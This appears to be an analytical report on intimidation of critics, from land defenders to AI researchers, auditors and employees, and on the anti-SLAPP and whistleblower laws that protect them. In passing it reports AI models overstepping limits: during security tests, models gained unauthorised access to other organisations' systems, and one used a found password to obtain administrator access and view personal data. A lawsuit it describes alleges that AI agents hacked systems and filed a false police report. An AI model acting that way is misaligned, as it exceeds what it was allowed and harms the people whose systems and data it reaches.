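The risk depends heavily on who controls the land. Where ownership is unsettled, people who want to occupy a community's territory can gain a great deal by driving it out. In November 2025, attackers shot Vicente Fernandes Vilhalva, a member of Brazil's Guarani Kaiowá people, during an assault on his community, which had long been trying to reclaim ancestral land. Brazil announced titles for ten Indigenous territories that month, but hundreds of applications were still pending.

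Armed groups pose a further danger that may be unrelated to any company. Thirteen of Colombia's killings in 2025 were in Cauca, a south-western region near cocaine routes to the Pacific. Four of the dead belonged to the Indigenous Guard, community patrols that protect local territory. Astrid Torres of the Colombian group Somos Defensores says armed groups there want to impose their own order against the communities and their authorities. A patrol that keeps out illegal miners may also obstruct drug traffickers, which makes the motive for a killing hard to establish.

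Impunity makes further attacks less risky for the attackers. DW reports that most of the killings of land and environmental defenders in 2024 remained unsolved, and that criminal groups were responsible for most attacks, with state forces involved in some. In allAfrica's *At Least 146 Land and Environmental Defenders Killed or Disappeared Globally*, Rachel Cox of Global Witness argues that the killings continue because governments fail to hold attackers to account. This is plausible, but the countries with the least effective courts often also have the most armed groups, so the two causes are hard to separate.

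The murder of Berta Cáceres shows how hard it can be to connect a killing to a company. Cáceres, an Indigenous leader in Honduras, had campaigned against a hydroelectric dam, and gunmen shot her at home in March 2016. In 2018 a court convicted seven men, including a former security chief and another employee of the dam company, DESA. In 2021 another court convicted DESA's former president, David Castillo, of helping to plan the murder, which he denied. Phone records were central to both trials, and without them the public record might have contained only the names of the hired gunmen.

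### Threats and attacks around AI

There is no public evidence that an AI company has arranged physical violence against a critic, but strangers have abused critics. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google dismissed her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Over the following months, people abused her and her supporters on Twitter, some from anonymous accounts. No public evidence connects the abuse to Google, so it is best attributed to people who sympathised with the company or had their own grudges.

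Local officials have received threats over data centres. In August 2026 the council in Marshall, Michigan, voted to block new ones for a year. Within ten days, police told its members about a credible death threat connected with the issue. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* notes that nobody knows whether the sender supports or opposes data centres. Officials who favour these projects have also received threats. A commissioner in Utah who approved one said that police were stationed outside his house.

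*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports arrests of residents at public meetings about data centres. Arresting a resident for criticising a project in their allotted time would be intimidation, but removing someone who refuses to let others speak is ordinary policing.

The most serious known attack was on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at his San Francisco home and set an outside gate alight. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that, according to the federal complaint, he had written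 about AI and "our impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) lists federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

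Critics who warn that AI could cause human extinction are not responsible for this attack merely because the suspect shared their fear. Linking them to it would require the same kind of evidence as linking a company to threats from its fans. Companies have good reason to protect their staff after an attack, but that does not justify treating peaceful critics as suspects, the way Energy Transfer's security contractor did at Standing Rock.

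Critics' deaths also need careful attribution. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law, died in San Francisco in November 2024. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and police found no evidence of foul play. His parents dispute the ruling. His criticism of OpenAI and the timing of his death are not evidence that anyone else was involved, and given the official finding, a count of attacks on critics should not include his death.

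## How likely these pressures are to reach AI researchers and auditors

No public evidence shows an AI company arranging violence against a critic, but OpenAI has subpoenaed critics and, in disputed circumstances, dismissed safety researchers. The argument that AI researchers and auditors should expect more of this has four premises:

1. Companies in other industries put pressure on critics when outside findings threatened large revenues, permits or legal liability.
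2. Findings about AI systems now threaten AI companies in the same way.
3. AI companies have the means to apply such pressure and can afford to use them.
4. What restrains AI companies is weaker than what tempts them.

If all four premises are true, more cases are likely, though we can't infer from this how much danger any one researcher is in. The premises also have to be true of the same kind of pressure. The use of hired gunmen in a mining dispute is evidence of what companies elsewhere have done, but it is relevant to AI only if an AI company could also find gunmen and expect to get away with using them.

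### What companies in other industries did

Tobacco provides some of the best evidence from outside technology. For *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder*, Matthes, Alebshehy and Gilmore (2023) spoke to 29 tobacco-control advocates and researchers from around the world, who described media attacks, online harassment, legal threats, freedom of information requests, death threats and surveillance. Matthes and colleagues call the surveillance "perceived or actual", since people who have received threats may suspect surveillance that isn't there. *Intimidation against advocates and researchers* (Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar pressure around tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food.

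Notorious cases are a biased sample for judging how common intimidation is. People remember Apotex and eBay because the companies behaved badly and somebody could prove it. Many other damaging findings probably drew only a press statement or no response. The tobacco interviews cannot correct for this, because 29 people's accounts of intimidation do not show how many of their colleagues escaped it.

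This objection shows that we can't conclude that companies usually treat critics this way. It weakens the claim that some companies do much less, and the argument so far depends only on that claim. The bias also causes some cases to be missed. Merck's emails about its critics became public only because patients sued, and researchers can't study cases where a company silenced someone without leaving a record.

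The eBay case is a poor fit for a different reason. The newsletter that eBay staff attacked did not seriously threaten the company's revenue, and its executives seem mainly to have been annoyed. A researcher therefore can't estimate the danger just from how much money a finding might cost the company.

### What a damaging finding could cost an AI company

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed for a share offering on 26 October 2026 and plans to list on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business. The company's computing commitments, which Mills (2026) puts at $750 billion in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, are more relevant here than its warnings about human extinction. Some of the contracts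 require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly.

Fixed costs like these make losing customers more damaging to profit. Suppose a company has $100 billion in annual revenue and has to pay $90 billion however much it sells. A safety finding that lost it customers worth 5% of its revenue would halve its profit.

Selling shares also exposes a company to a new legal risk. Under American securities law, investors can recover losses from the company if its registration statement contained a materially false claim, even an honest mistake. An auditor who disproved a safety claim in the filing could give those investors grounds to sue.

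The same rule encourages companies to disclose risks, because investors have trouble suing over risks they were told about. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. An outsider would now do the company little harm by describing these four models, but could do a great deal by finding a fifth that had gained such access.

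OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its models, according to *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026). It also faces lawsuits from state governments. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that safety rules should apply to the whole industry. The judge had not ruled by mid-November.

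Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. According to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, the states argue that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, not that the model is dangerous. This makes independent testing more threatening to OpenAI. If the company had advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers, a researcher who shows that it gives self-harm advice has found evidence of deception as well as a fault.

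In the most ambitious lawsuit, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco state court on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits say the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers.

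Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack on Hugging Face. It also alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including using AI to build better AI. No court had ruled on the claims at filing. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

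The nonprofits are asking for a great deal, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already urged caution about suits of this kind. But even a lawsuit that is likely to fail makes a bad finding more damaging to the companies, because the complaint depends on documented incidents. The next researcher to document one may be supplying evidence against five companies.

The lawsuit also gives the companies new ways to demand information. California allows private groups to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. The companies can therefore legitimately ask how the groups spend their money, whereas OpenAI had much less reason to ask Encode about its spending. OpenAI subpoenaed Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology in 2025, but this evidently did not deter the group from serving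 as one of the nonprofits' legal teams.

Auditors could be drawn into lawsuits without having criticised anyone. METR, for example, has seen internal material at several of the defendants, and either side might want its notes as evidence. An auditor that expected this might keep fewer notes.

### What AI companies could afford to do

Most of the legal and contractual tools take little money or effort to use. An American lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, a developer can close a tester's account in minutes, and an AI agent can compile a dossier for about $100. Suing a small nonprofit would be a negligible expense for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments.

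Violence is much less likely to reach AI researchers. Killings of land defenders are concentrated in places where people are fighting over land and killers rarely face trial. Neither condition usually applies to an AI researcher in London or San Francisco. The motive is also weaker. Driving out a community can free its land for a mine, but killing a researcher would not remove a paper from the internet and would draw attention to its findings. The record of killings in extractive industries is therefore not a reason to raise estimates of the danger to people who test chatbots.

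Law enforcement deters stalking and harassment less effectively. eBay staff terrorised a couple in a Massachusetts suburb with competent police, and all seven culprits later pleaded guilty. The threat of prison didn't deter them because they expected to get away with it.

People who want AI regulation also have money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes one of the group's founders promising that "no elected official will stand alone" when they support safeguards. That promise covers politicians, so it would not have helped the Midas Project, whose founder could not buy legal insurance.

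### Temptations and restraints

AI companies need evaluators that other people trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers, investors and governments will trust advanced AI only if independent experts can check developers' claims using non-public information. If a company sued METR over a critical report, METR's next favourable report would be less convincing, because readers would wonder whether the lawsuit had influenced it. This is a good reason to expect few open attacks on respected auditors.

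A company still needs a credible auditor, but it may be able to replace one that annoyed it with another. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They recommend standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The need for credibility also does little to protect campaigners and outside researchers, because a developer can sell its product without their approval.

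Dissent among staff makes harsh treatment of critics riskier for a company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to the risks of AI in the following days. Punishing either man would probably have increased that attention, and skilled researchers can easily find work at a competitor.

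But embarrassment often comes too late to help. OpenAI abandoned its threat to departing employees' equity only after a journalist published the terms, and a senior employee's public criticism came after the subpoenas had been sent. Staff can also become afraid to speak up. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the three researchers warned their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts. If they are right, the dismissals have weakened one of the main restraints on OpenAI.

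Some developers invite criticism. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its hardware, offices and internal tools. Neely reports that METR will publish its own risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, though it decides what falls into each category, and METR can state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are still considerably better than the usual ones. Together with the incidents in the share filing, they are the best evidence against the view that AI companies will suppress whatever embarrasses them.

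A company that welcomes one critic may still mistreat another. OpenAI let METR publish an unflattering report on the Hugging Face incident, then dismissed the employee who was METR's technical contact, for reasons still in dispute. The invitation to METR is no evidence either way about how the company treats employees.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but this restrains it less than the name suggests. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a mistreated researcher could not. Mills expects pressure from investors to make the company's commercial aims conflict with its safety commitments.

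Politics can also discourage openness. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This had arguably already happened. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in August a district court found the government's actions retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Other companies may conclude that they are better off keeping safety disagreements private, including those their auditors raise.

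Whether a company retaliates against a critic therefore depends a lot on how visible the retaliation would be to outsiders. A lawsuit against a well-known auditor would be public, expensive and probably self-defeating. The company could instead decline to renew the auditor's access, which costs almost nothing and requires no explanation.

### Which critics face which pressures

In the table, "already happened" means this kind of critic has faced the pressure in a dispute about AI or its data centres, whether or not a company behaved improperly. "Plausible" means there is a clear motive and method, or a close precedent from another field. "Little evidence" means the public record contains no confirmed case and the motive or method is weak.

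| Critic | Lawsuit or legal demand | Loss of job, access or funding | Surveillance | Smear or harassment | Physical violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Already happened: OpenAI's old exit terms threatened departing staff's equity | Already happened: OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for disputed reasons | Already happened: OpenAI reportedly asked to see personal phones during a leak inquiry | Already happened: strangers abused Timnit Gebru after she left Google | Little evidence: suspicion would immediately fall on the employer |
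| Auditor | Plausible: confidentiality agreements give the company grounds to sue | Plausible: the company can end access without a reason | Plausible: auditors leave records when they use company hardware | Little evidence: the company needs others to trust its auditors | Little evidence: colleagues could still publish the report |
| Outside researcher | Plausible: X sued over scraping, but suits over model testing are mainly a fear | Already happened: Midjourney suspended an account used for research | Plausible: the developer can read what a tester types | Plausible: named authors are easy for a company's fans to find | Little evidence: the published data would survive |
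| Journalist | Already happened: Entergy sued newspapers over Google's data centre payments | Plausible: companies can refuse interviews and early access | Plausible: Hewlett-Packard obtained reporters' phone records | Plausible: hostile readers can act without a company's help | Little evidence: an attack would draw attention to the story |
| Campaigner | Already happened: OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits | Plausible: donors may avoid a group whose records a company wants | Plausible: Energy Transfer's contractor tried to infiltrate protests | Plausible: Facebook's consultants spread a misleading story about funding | Little evidence: most AI disputes do not involve control of land |
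| Resident | Already happened: Entergy sued a nurse who had requested public records | Little evidence: data centre owners rarely employ their opponents | Plausible: security firms have watched pipeline protesters | Plausible: officials on both sides of data centre disputes have received threats | Plausible: where land is disputed and killers go unpunished |

The table marks no pressure on auditors as "already happened", but cases may have gone unnoticed because an outsider would struggle to tell a punished auditor from one whose contract had simply ended.

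The risks vary by country. American courts rarely stop a publication in advance, but each side in a lawsuit can demand large numbers of documents and usually pays its own lawyers. Most American employers can also dismiss staff without giving a reason, whereas employers in much of Europe must be able to justify a dismissal. In countries where a company can start a criminal defamation case by filing a complaint, critics risk prison as well as financial loss. Organizations with staff in several countries are more exposed, as Reuters found in India. The US government may also ban European critics of American platforms from entering the country.

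Physical danger varies even more. In a region with armed groups, someone investigating the mines that supply metals for computer chips faces roughly the same risks as other land defenders there, and the connection to AI would neither cause nor reduce those risks.

A critic's size affects which kind of pressure works. The Midas Project had one employee and an annual income below $75,000, so a lawsuit that cost $150,000 a year to defend would take more than twice its income. An organisation with $5 million a year would spend 3% of its income on the same case. Large groups can better withstand legal costs but have more to lose in damages, as when a court entered judgment against Greenpeace for $345 million. A tiny group with no assets is a poor target for damages, but its founder still has to pay a lawyer. University researchers may have access to good lawyers, but a university can decline to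 defend a study even after clearing its author of serious error, as happened to Betty Dong.

### What evaluators themselves warn about

Evaluators have written mostly about losing their independence, and little about lawsuits or threats. The many contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all test AI systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms, and that good-faith research have legal protection. They do not estimate how often companies punish auditors. The contributors and their employers do not necessarily agree with everything in the paper.

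The paper also describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what companies tell them. A company that is unhappy with an auditor can therefore weaken the next report by answering fewer questions, without having to threaten anyone. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible.

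The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's 2025 survey on threats covers technology researchers in general. AI auditors work under contracts with the companies they study, so their experience could be quite different.

### One estimate, and why it doesn't predict next year

The rate is easiest to estimate for the 2025 subpoenas because the recipients identified themselves. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven. The rate also depends on how many similar organisations could have received a subpoena, which is harder to determine.

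The Tech Oversight Project's *Coalition Letter* (2026) provides a narrow list for comparison. In it, 14 groups urged Democratic members of Congress to reject support from an AI industry political fund. The comparison is reasonable because these groups also campaign publicly against the industry's aims. If none of the seven signed the letter, the two lists together contain 21 organisations.

A wider list also includes people who study AI companies without necessarily campaigning against them. Brundage and colleagues' contributors have 27 named affiliations, including universities, think tanks, evaluators and a few businesses. None of these is one of the seven, so the wider list has 48 organisations if there is no other overlap.

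| Comparison group | Organisations | Share subpoenaed |
|---|---|---|
| The seven recipients and the letter's signatories | 21 | 7 ÷ 21 = 33% |
| The same groups and the audit paper's affiliations | 48 | 7 ÷ 48 = 15% |

If all seven had signed the letter, the shares would be 50% and 17%. Both lists leave out many small organisations that never sign anything, which makes the shares too high. The numerator may be too low, because some recipients could have kept quiet.

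None of the seven known subpoena recipients comes from the audit paper's 27 affiliations, which is mildly encouraging for auditors. However, even if each organisation had independently faced a 10% chance of a subpoena, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the 27 would have received one.

Neither 33% nor 15% predicts next year's risk, mainly because the chances were not independent. One company, in one lawsuit, chose groups that had opposed one corporate restructuring. That lawsuit has been tried and its discovery stage is over, so it is unlikely to produce seven more subpoenas. The new cases against AI companies could easily produce others, and their targets will depend on which records the lawyers want. An evaluator that has never campaigned against anyone could be among the first targets because it saw what happened inside a company.

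## Laws that protect speakers and whistleblowers

Two kinds of law protect critics from lawsuits and from being fired. Anti-SLAPP laws let a court end a weak lawsuit over speech early, and usually make the claimant pay the defendant's legal costs. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report certain problems to certain recipients. Neither gives much protection to an evaluator subpoenaed in someone else's case, because most of these laws deal with claims against the speaker or harm to an employee.

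### How an anti-SLAPP motion works

California's law, section 425.16 of its Code of Civil Procedure, dates from 1992. A defendant uses it in four steps:

1. Within 60 days of receiving the complaint, the defendant asks the judge to strike the claims. This automatically pauses discovery, usually the most expensive part of a lawsuit.
2. The defendant shows that the claims arise from protected activity, such as public statements on an issue of public interest or conduct that furthers free speech. In X's case against CCDH, Judge Breyer accepted that collecting posts for a report qualified.
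3. The claimant must then produce evidence that would be enough to win if a jury believed it. The judge does not decide which side's witnesses are more credible, so a claim needs only minimal merit to survive.
4. If the claimant fails, the judge strikes the claims and the claimant pays the defendant's reasonable legal costs. If the motion fails, the case continues, and the defendant pays the claimant's costs only if the motion was frivolous or meant to cause delay.

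The judge does not have to decide why the claimant sued. A sincere claimant with no evidence will lose, and a company with an arguable claim will survive the motion even if it wants to silence a critic.

The earlier invented example illustrates the value of such a motion. The research group faced a $1 million claim, legal costs of $150,000 a year for three years and a 10% chance of losing. Suppose a motion costs $75,000 and has an 80% chance of success, in which case the company must repay the group $60,000. If the motion fails, the group still pays for the full three years and has a 50% chance of losing at trial, so its overall chance of losing remains 10%.

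| Outcome | Cost without the law | Chance | Cost with the law | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group wins the motion | Not available | 0% | $15,000 | 80% |
| Group wins at trial | $450,000 | 90% | $525,000 | 10% |
| Group loses at trial | $1.45 million | 10% | $1.525 million | 10% |
| **Expected loss** | **$550,000** | | **$217,000** | |

Most of the saving comes from ending the case early. Even without the $60,000 repayment, the expected loss would fall to $265,000. But the prospect of repayment may persuade a lawyer to take the case without charging the group, which matters a great deal if the group cannot raise $75,000.

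The law does less to discourage the company. If its own lawyers charge $150,000 for the motion, losing costs it $210,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue of $10 billion. It may still think the suit is worth trying if the group has a reasonable chance of giving in first.

### Forty states and a gap in the federal courts

As of March 2026, 40 states and the District of Columbia had anti-SLAPP laws, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Anti-SLAPP Legal Guide*. The National Law Review counted Michigan as the 39th state with one that month. The counts probably differ because South Dakota's law didn't take effect until July.

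Anti-SLAPP laws vary a lot by state. Massachusetts protects people only when a claimant sues them for petitioning the government, while California also protects speech to the general public. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Latest Developments* notes that Virginia's law lets judges award costs to someone who defeats a subpoena, but has no special procedure for ending a case early. Texas narrowed its law in 2019. One new exemption covers trade secret claims that arise from employment, so a Texas company that sues a former engineer for taking secrets doesn't face an anti-SLAPP motion.

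States have been moving towards a common model, the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, which a national body of lawyers drafted for states to copy. By July 2026, 17 states had adopted a version of it.

A claimant can avoid many of these laws by suing in federal court, which is often possible when the two sides come from different states or the claim relies on a federal statute. Several federal appeals courts have held that states cannot add requirements, such as making the claimant produce evidence before discovery, because federal rules already set out when a judge may end a case before trial. The appeals courts covering Texas, Georgia, New Mexico and Washington, D.C. have refused to apply those places' laws, but the one covering Maine has applied Maine's.

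This affects critics of technology companies. X sued Media Matters in a federal court in Texas, where the appeals court had ruled in 2019 that the state's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal cases. Arkansas also has an anti-SLAPP law, but Entergy brought its suit in federal court. Stern compares Entergy's suit with a similar recent one in a California state court, and argues that only the California defendant had a real remedy against the person suing.

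California's law also offers defendants less protection in federal court than it used to. In 2025 eleven Ninth Circuit judges unanimously held that defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court can no longer appeal immediately. Four of them wanted federal courts to stop applying the law. If that view prevails, a research group in CCDH's position will have to rely on the ordinary rules for dismissing a case, under which claimants rarely have to pay the defendant's legal fees. State anti-SLAPP laws generally do not cover federal claims anyway, so Breyer had to dismiss X's claim under the federal computer-access law separately.

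Congress could close the gap with a federal anti-SLAPP law but has never passed one. The SPEAK FREE Act of 2015 would have created a federal motion to dismiss SLAPPs. It had sponsors from both parties and got a committee hearing in 2016, but it expired. Representative Jamie Raskin's anti-SLAPP bills of 2022 and 2024 also expired.

### Honest claimants

Anti-SLAPP laws can also block lawsuits by people with a genuine grievance. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that a well-known engineer faked safety tests. If the engineer counts as a public figure, she must show that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The best evidence is probably in the reporter's emails, but the newspaper's anti-SLAPP motion pauses discovery before she can see them. If she loses the motion, she also has to pay the newspaper's legal fees.

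Companies can use these motions too. A researcher who sued a company over a smear might face one herself.

Some judges have accepted a version of this objection. Washington's highest court struck down that state's law in 2015 because it let judges decide disputed facts in non-frivolous cases, which violated the right to a jury trial. Wyoming, one of the ten states without a law, considered the subject in 2026, and Crolla (2026) briefed its legislators in *Topic Summary* on other state courts' decisions to overturn such laws.

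Supporters reply that a well-drafted law stops only claims that would fail anyway. Washington's 2021 replacement law uses roughly the same standards judges already use to end cases without a trial, but lets the defendant invoke them sooner. California lets a claimant request specific evidence while evidence-gathering is otherwise paused. In 2003, its legislature also excluded some public-interest lawsuits and disputes over commercial advertising after finding that defendants had abused the motion.

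This reply is convincing for a claimant who already has the evidence, such as a factory owner whose bank records disprove a bribery story. It is weaker for the engineer, who must persuade the judge that emails she hasn't yet read probably contain what she needs. A judge who grants requests for evidence too readily would restore much of the cost that the law is meant to remove, so any version of the law will fail some honest people on one side or the other.

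### The European directive

The European Union's anti-SLAPP directive provides separate remedies for the two types of claim it covers. One type is the "manifestly unfounded" claim, which a court can dismiss at the earliest possible stage. Once the defendant asks for dismissal, the claimant must substantiate the claim. The claimant can appeal against a dismissal.

If a case is abusive, the court can make the claimant pay the defendant's full legal costs, unless they are excessive, and impose a penalty. It can do so even if the claimant withdraws the claim, so a European company that sued a newspaper and dropped the case weeks later, as Entergy did, could still have to pay.

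The court can also require the claimant to deposit money for the defendant's costs while the case continues. The deposit is important when a case is abusive but not manifestly unfounded, such as a huge demand over a minor injury. The court cannot dismiss such a case early, and the defendant may have to wait until it ends for compensation.

The directive covers only cross-border cases, but it counts a case as cross-border unless both sides, the court and every other relevant element are in the same member state. A dispute between a Polish newspaper and a Polish mining company would usually fall outside the rules. The limit is less of a problem for European critics of AI companies, since an American developer that sued a Dutch researcher in Amsterdam would be bringing a cross-border case. The directive also protects preparatory work directly linked to a publication, which should help researchers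 sued over how they collected data.

The EU directive requires member states' courts to refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU against a person or organisation based there if the case is manifestly unfounded or abusive under national law. This could protect Greenpeace International's assets in Europe from Energy Transfer, but not the assets of Greenpeace's American organisations. The directive does not cover arbitration, so it would not help someone like Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom Meta pursued through a private arbitrator.

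EU member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the Anti-SLAPP Directive into national law. Denmark has an opt-out, and only six of the other 26 had a final law in force by then: France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (Van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) also lists Cyprus's law as final but does not give the date it took effect.

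On 15 July the European Commission began proceedings against 14 states that had not reported complete measures to transpose the Anti-SLAPP Directive, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026). They include Ireland, where X's subsidiary sued Media Matters, and the Netherlands, where Greenpeace International is suing Energy Transfer. The Dutch government's draft changes only the rule on deposits for costs. Critics may therefore not yet have the directive's protection in their local courts.

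The directive does not bind the United Kingdom. Its Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 provides for the early dismissal of SLAPPs in England and Wales, but only when the defendant's speech concerned economic crime. A researcher who accused an AI company of defrauding investors about safety might qualify for early dismissal, while one who showed that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice probably would not. A bill to protect speech on other subjects lapsed when Parliament dissolved before the 2024 election.

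### What whistleblower laws cover

An anti-SLAPP law can help an employee whose company sues over a public comment, but it does not stop the company from dismissing them. Whistleblower laws protect employees from dismissal if the law covers both the type of disclosure and the person or body that receives it.

| Law | Who can use it | Which disclosures | To whom | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
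| California's SB 53 and general labour law | Employees; only certain safety staff for risks that break no law | Breaches of law and catastrophic risks | Authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | Damages and court orders |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law and specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety | The employer or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
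| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, trainees and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or authorities; the public in limited cases | Compensation and reversal of the retaliation |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees; also contractors in a later version | Breaches of federal law and specific, substantial dangers | The employer, Congress or federal authorities | Reinstatement and double back pay |

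The first three are in force. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Any employee can report a breach of the law to the authorities, including a false public statement about safety or a failure to report a serious incident. Only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents are protected when they report a danger that involves no breach of the law.

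LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that nobody yet knows how many employees the law's whistleblower protections cover. A broad reading would include everyone who works on information security, but a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group.

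The danger must also be catastrophic. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A risk of killing 40 people would not qualify unless the company was also breaking the law. New York's general law has no such threshold, so it better protects employees there who warn about ordinary dangers. It also helps them more than the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, which mainly regulates what developers must do and disclose.

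SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The largest developers must also let safety staff report anonymously inside the company, update the person who reported every month and inform the board every quarter. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A private lawsuit is a much greater deterrent if the employee can afford one.

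The EU's AI Act extended the Whistleblower Directive to cover reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive puts the burden of proof on the employer, protects relatives and colleagues at risk of retaliation, and stops companies using confidentiality agreements to block valid reports. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But an engineer dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use these protections.

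The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a national standard for protecting AI whistleblowers in American workplaces. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee (U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). More than a year later it had not advanced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says 22 groups had endorsed it. Chuck Grassley, its main sponsor, chairs the Judiciary Committee, which does not control the bill.

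In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a broader law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with its own whistleblower section. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the defence bill in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Senators propose many amendments that never reach the final text, so the proposal is weak evidence that this one will.

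### Three people with the same finding

Suppose three people learn that a developer is testing a powerful model without adequate monitoring. One employee tells a regulator, another tells an outside safety researcher, and a researcher who has no contract with the developer finds the problem independently and publishes it.

| Person | California | New York | European Union | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
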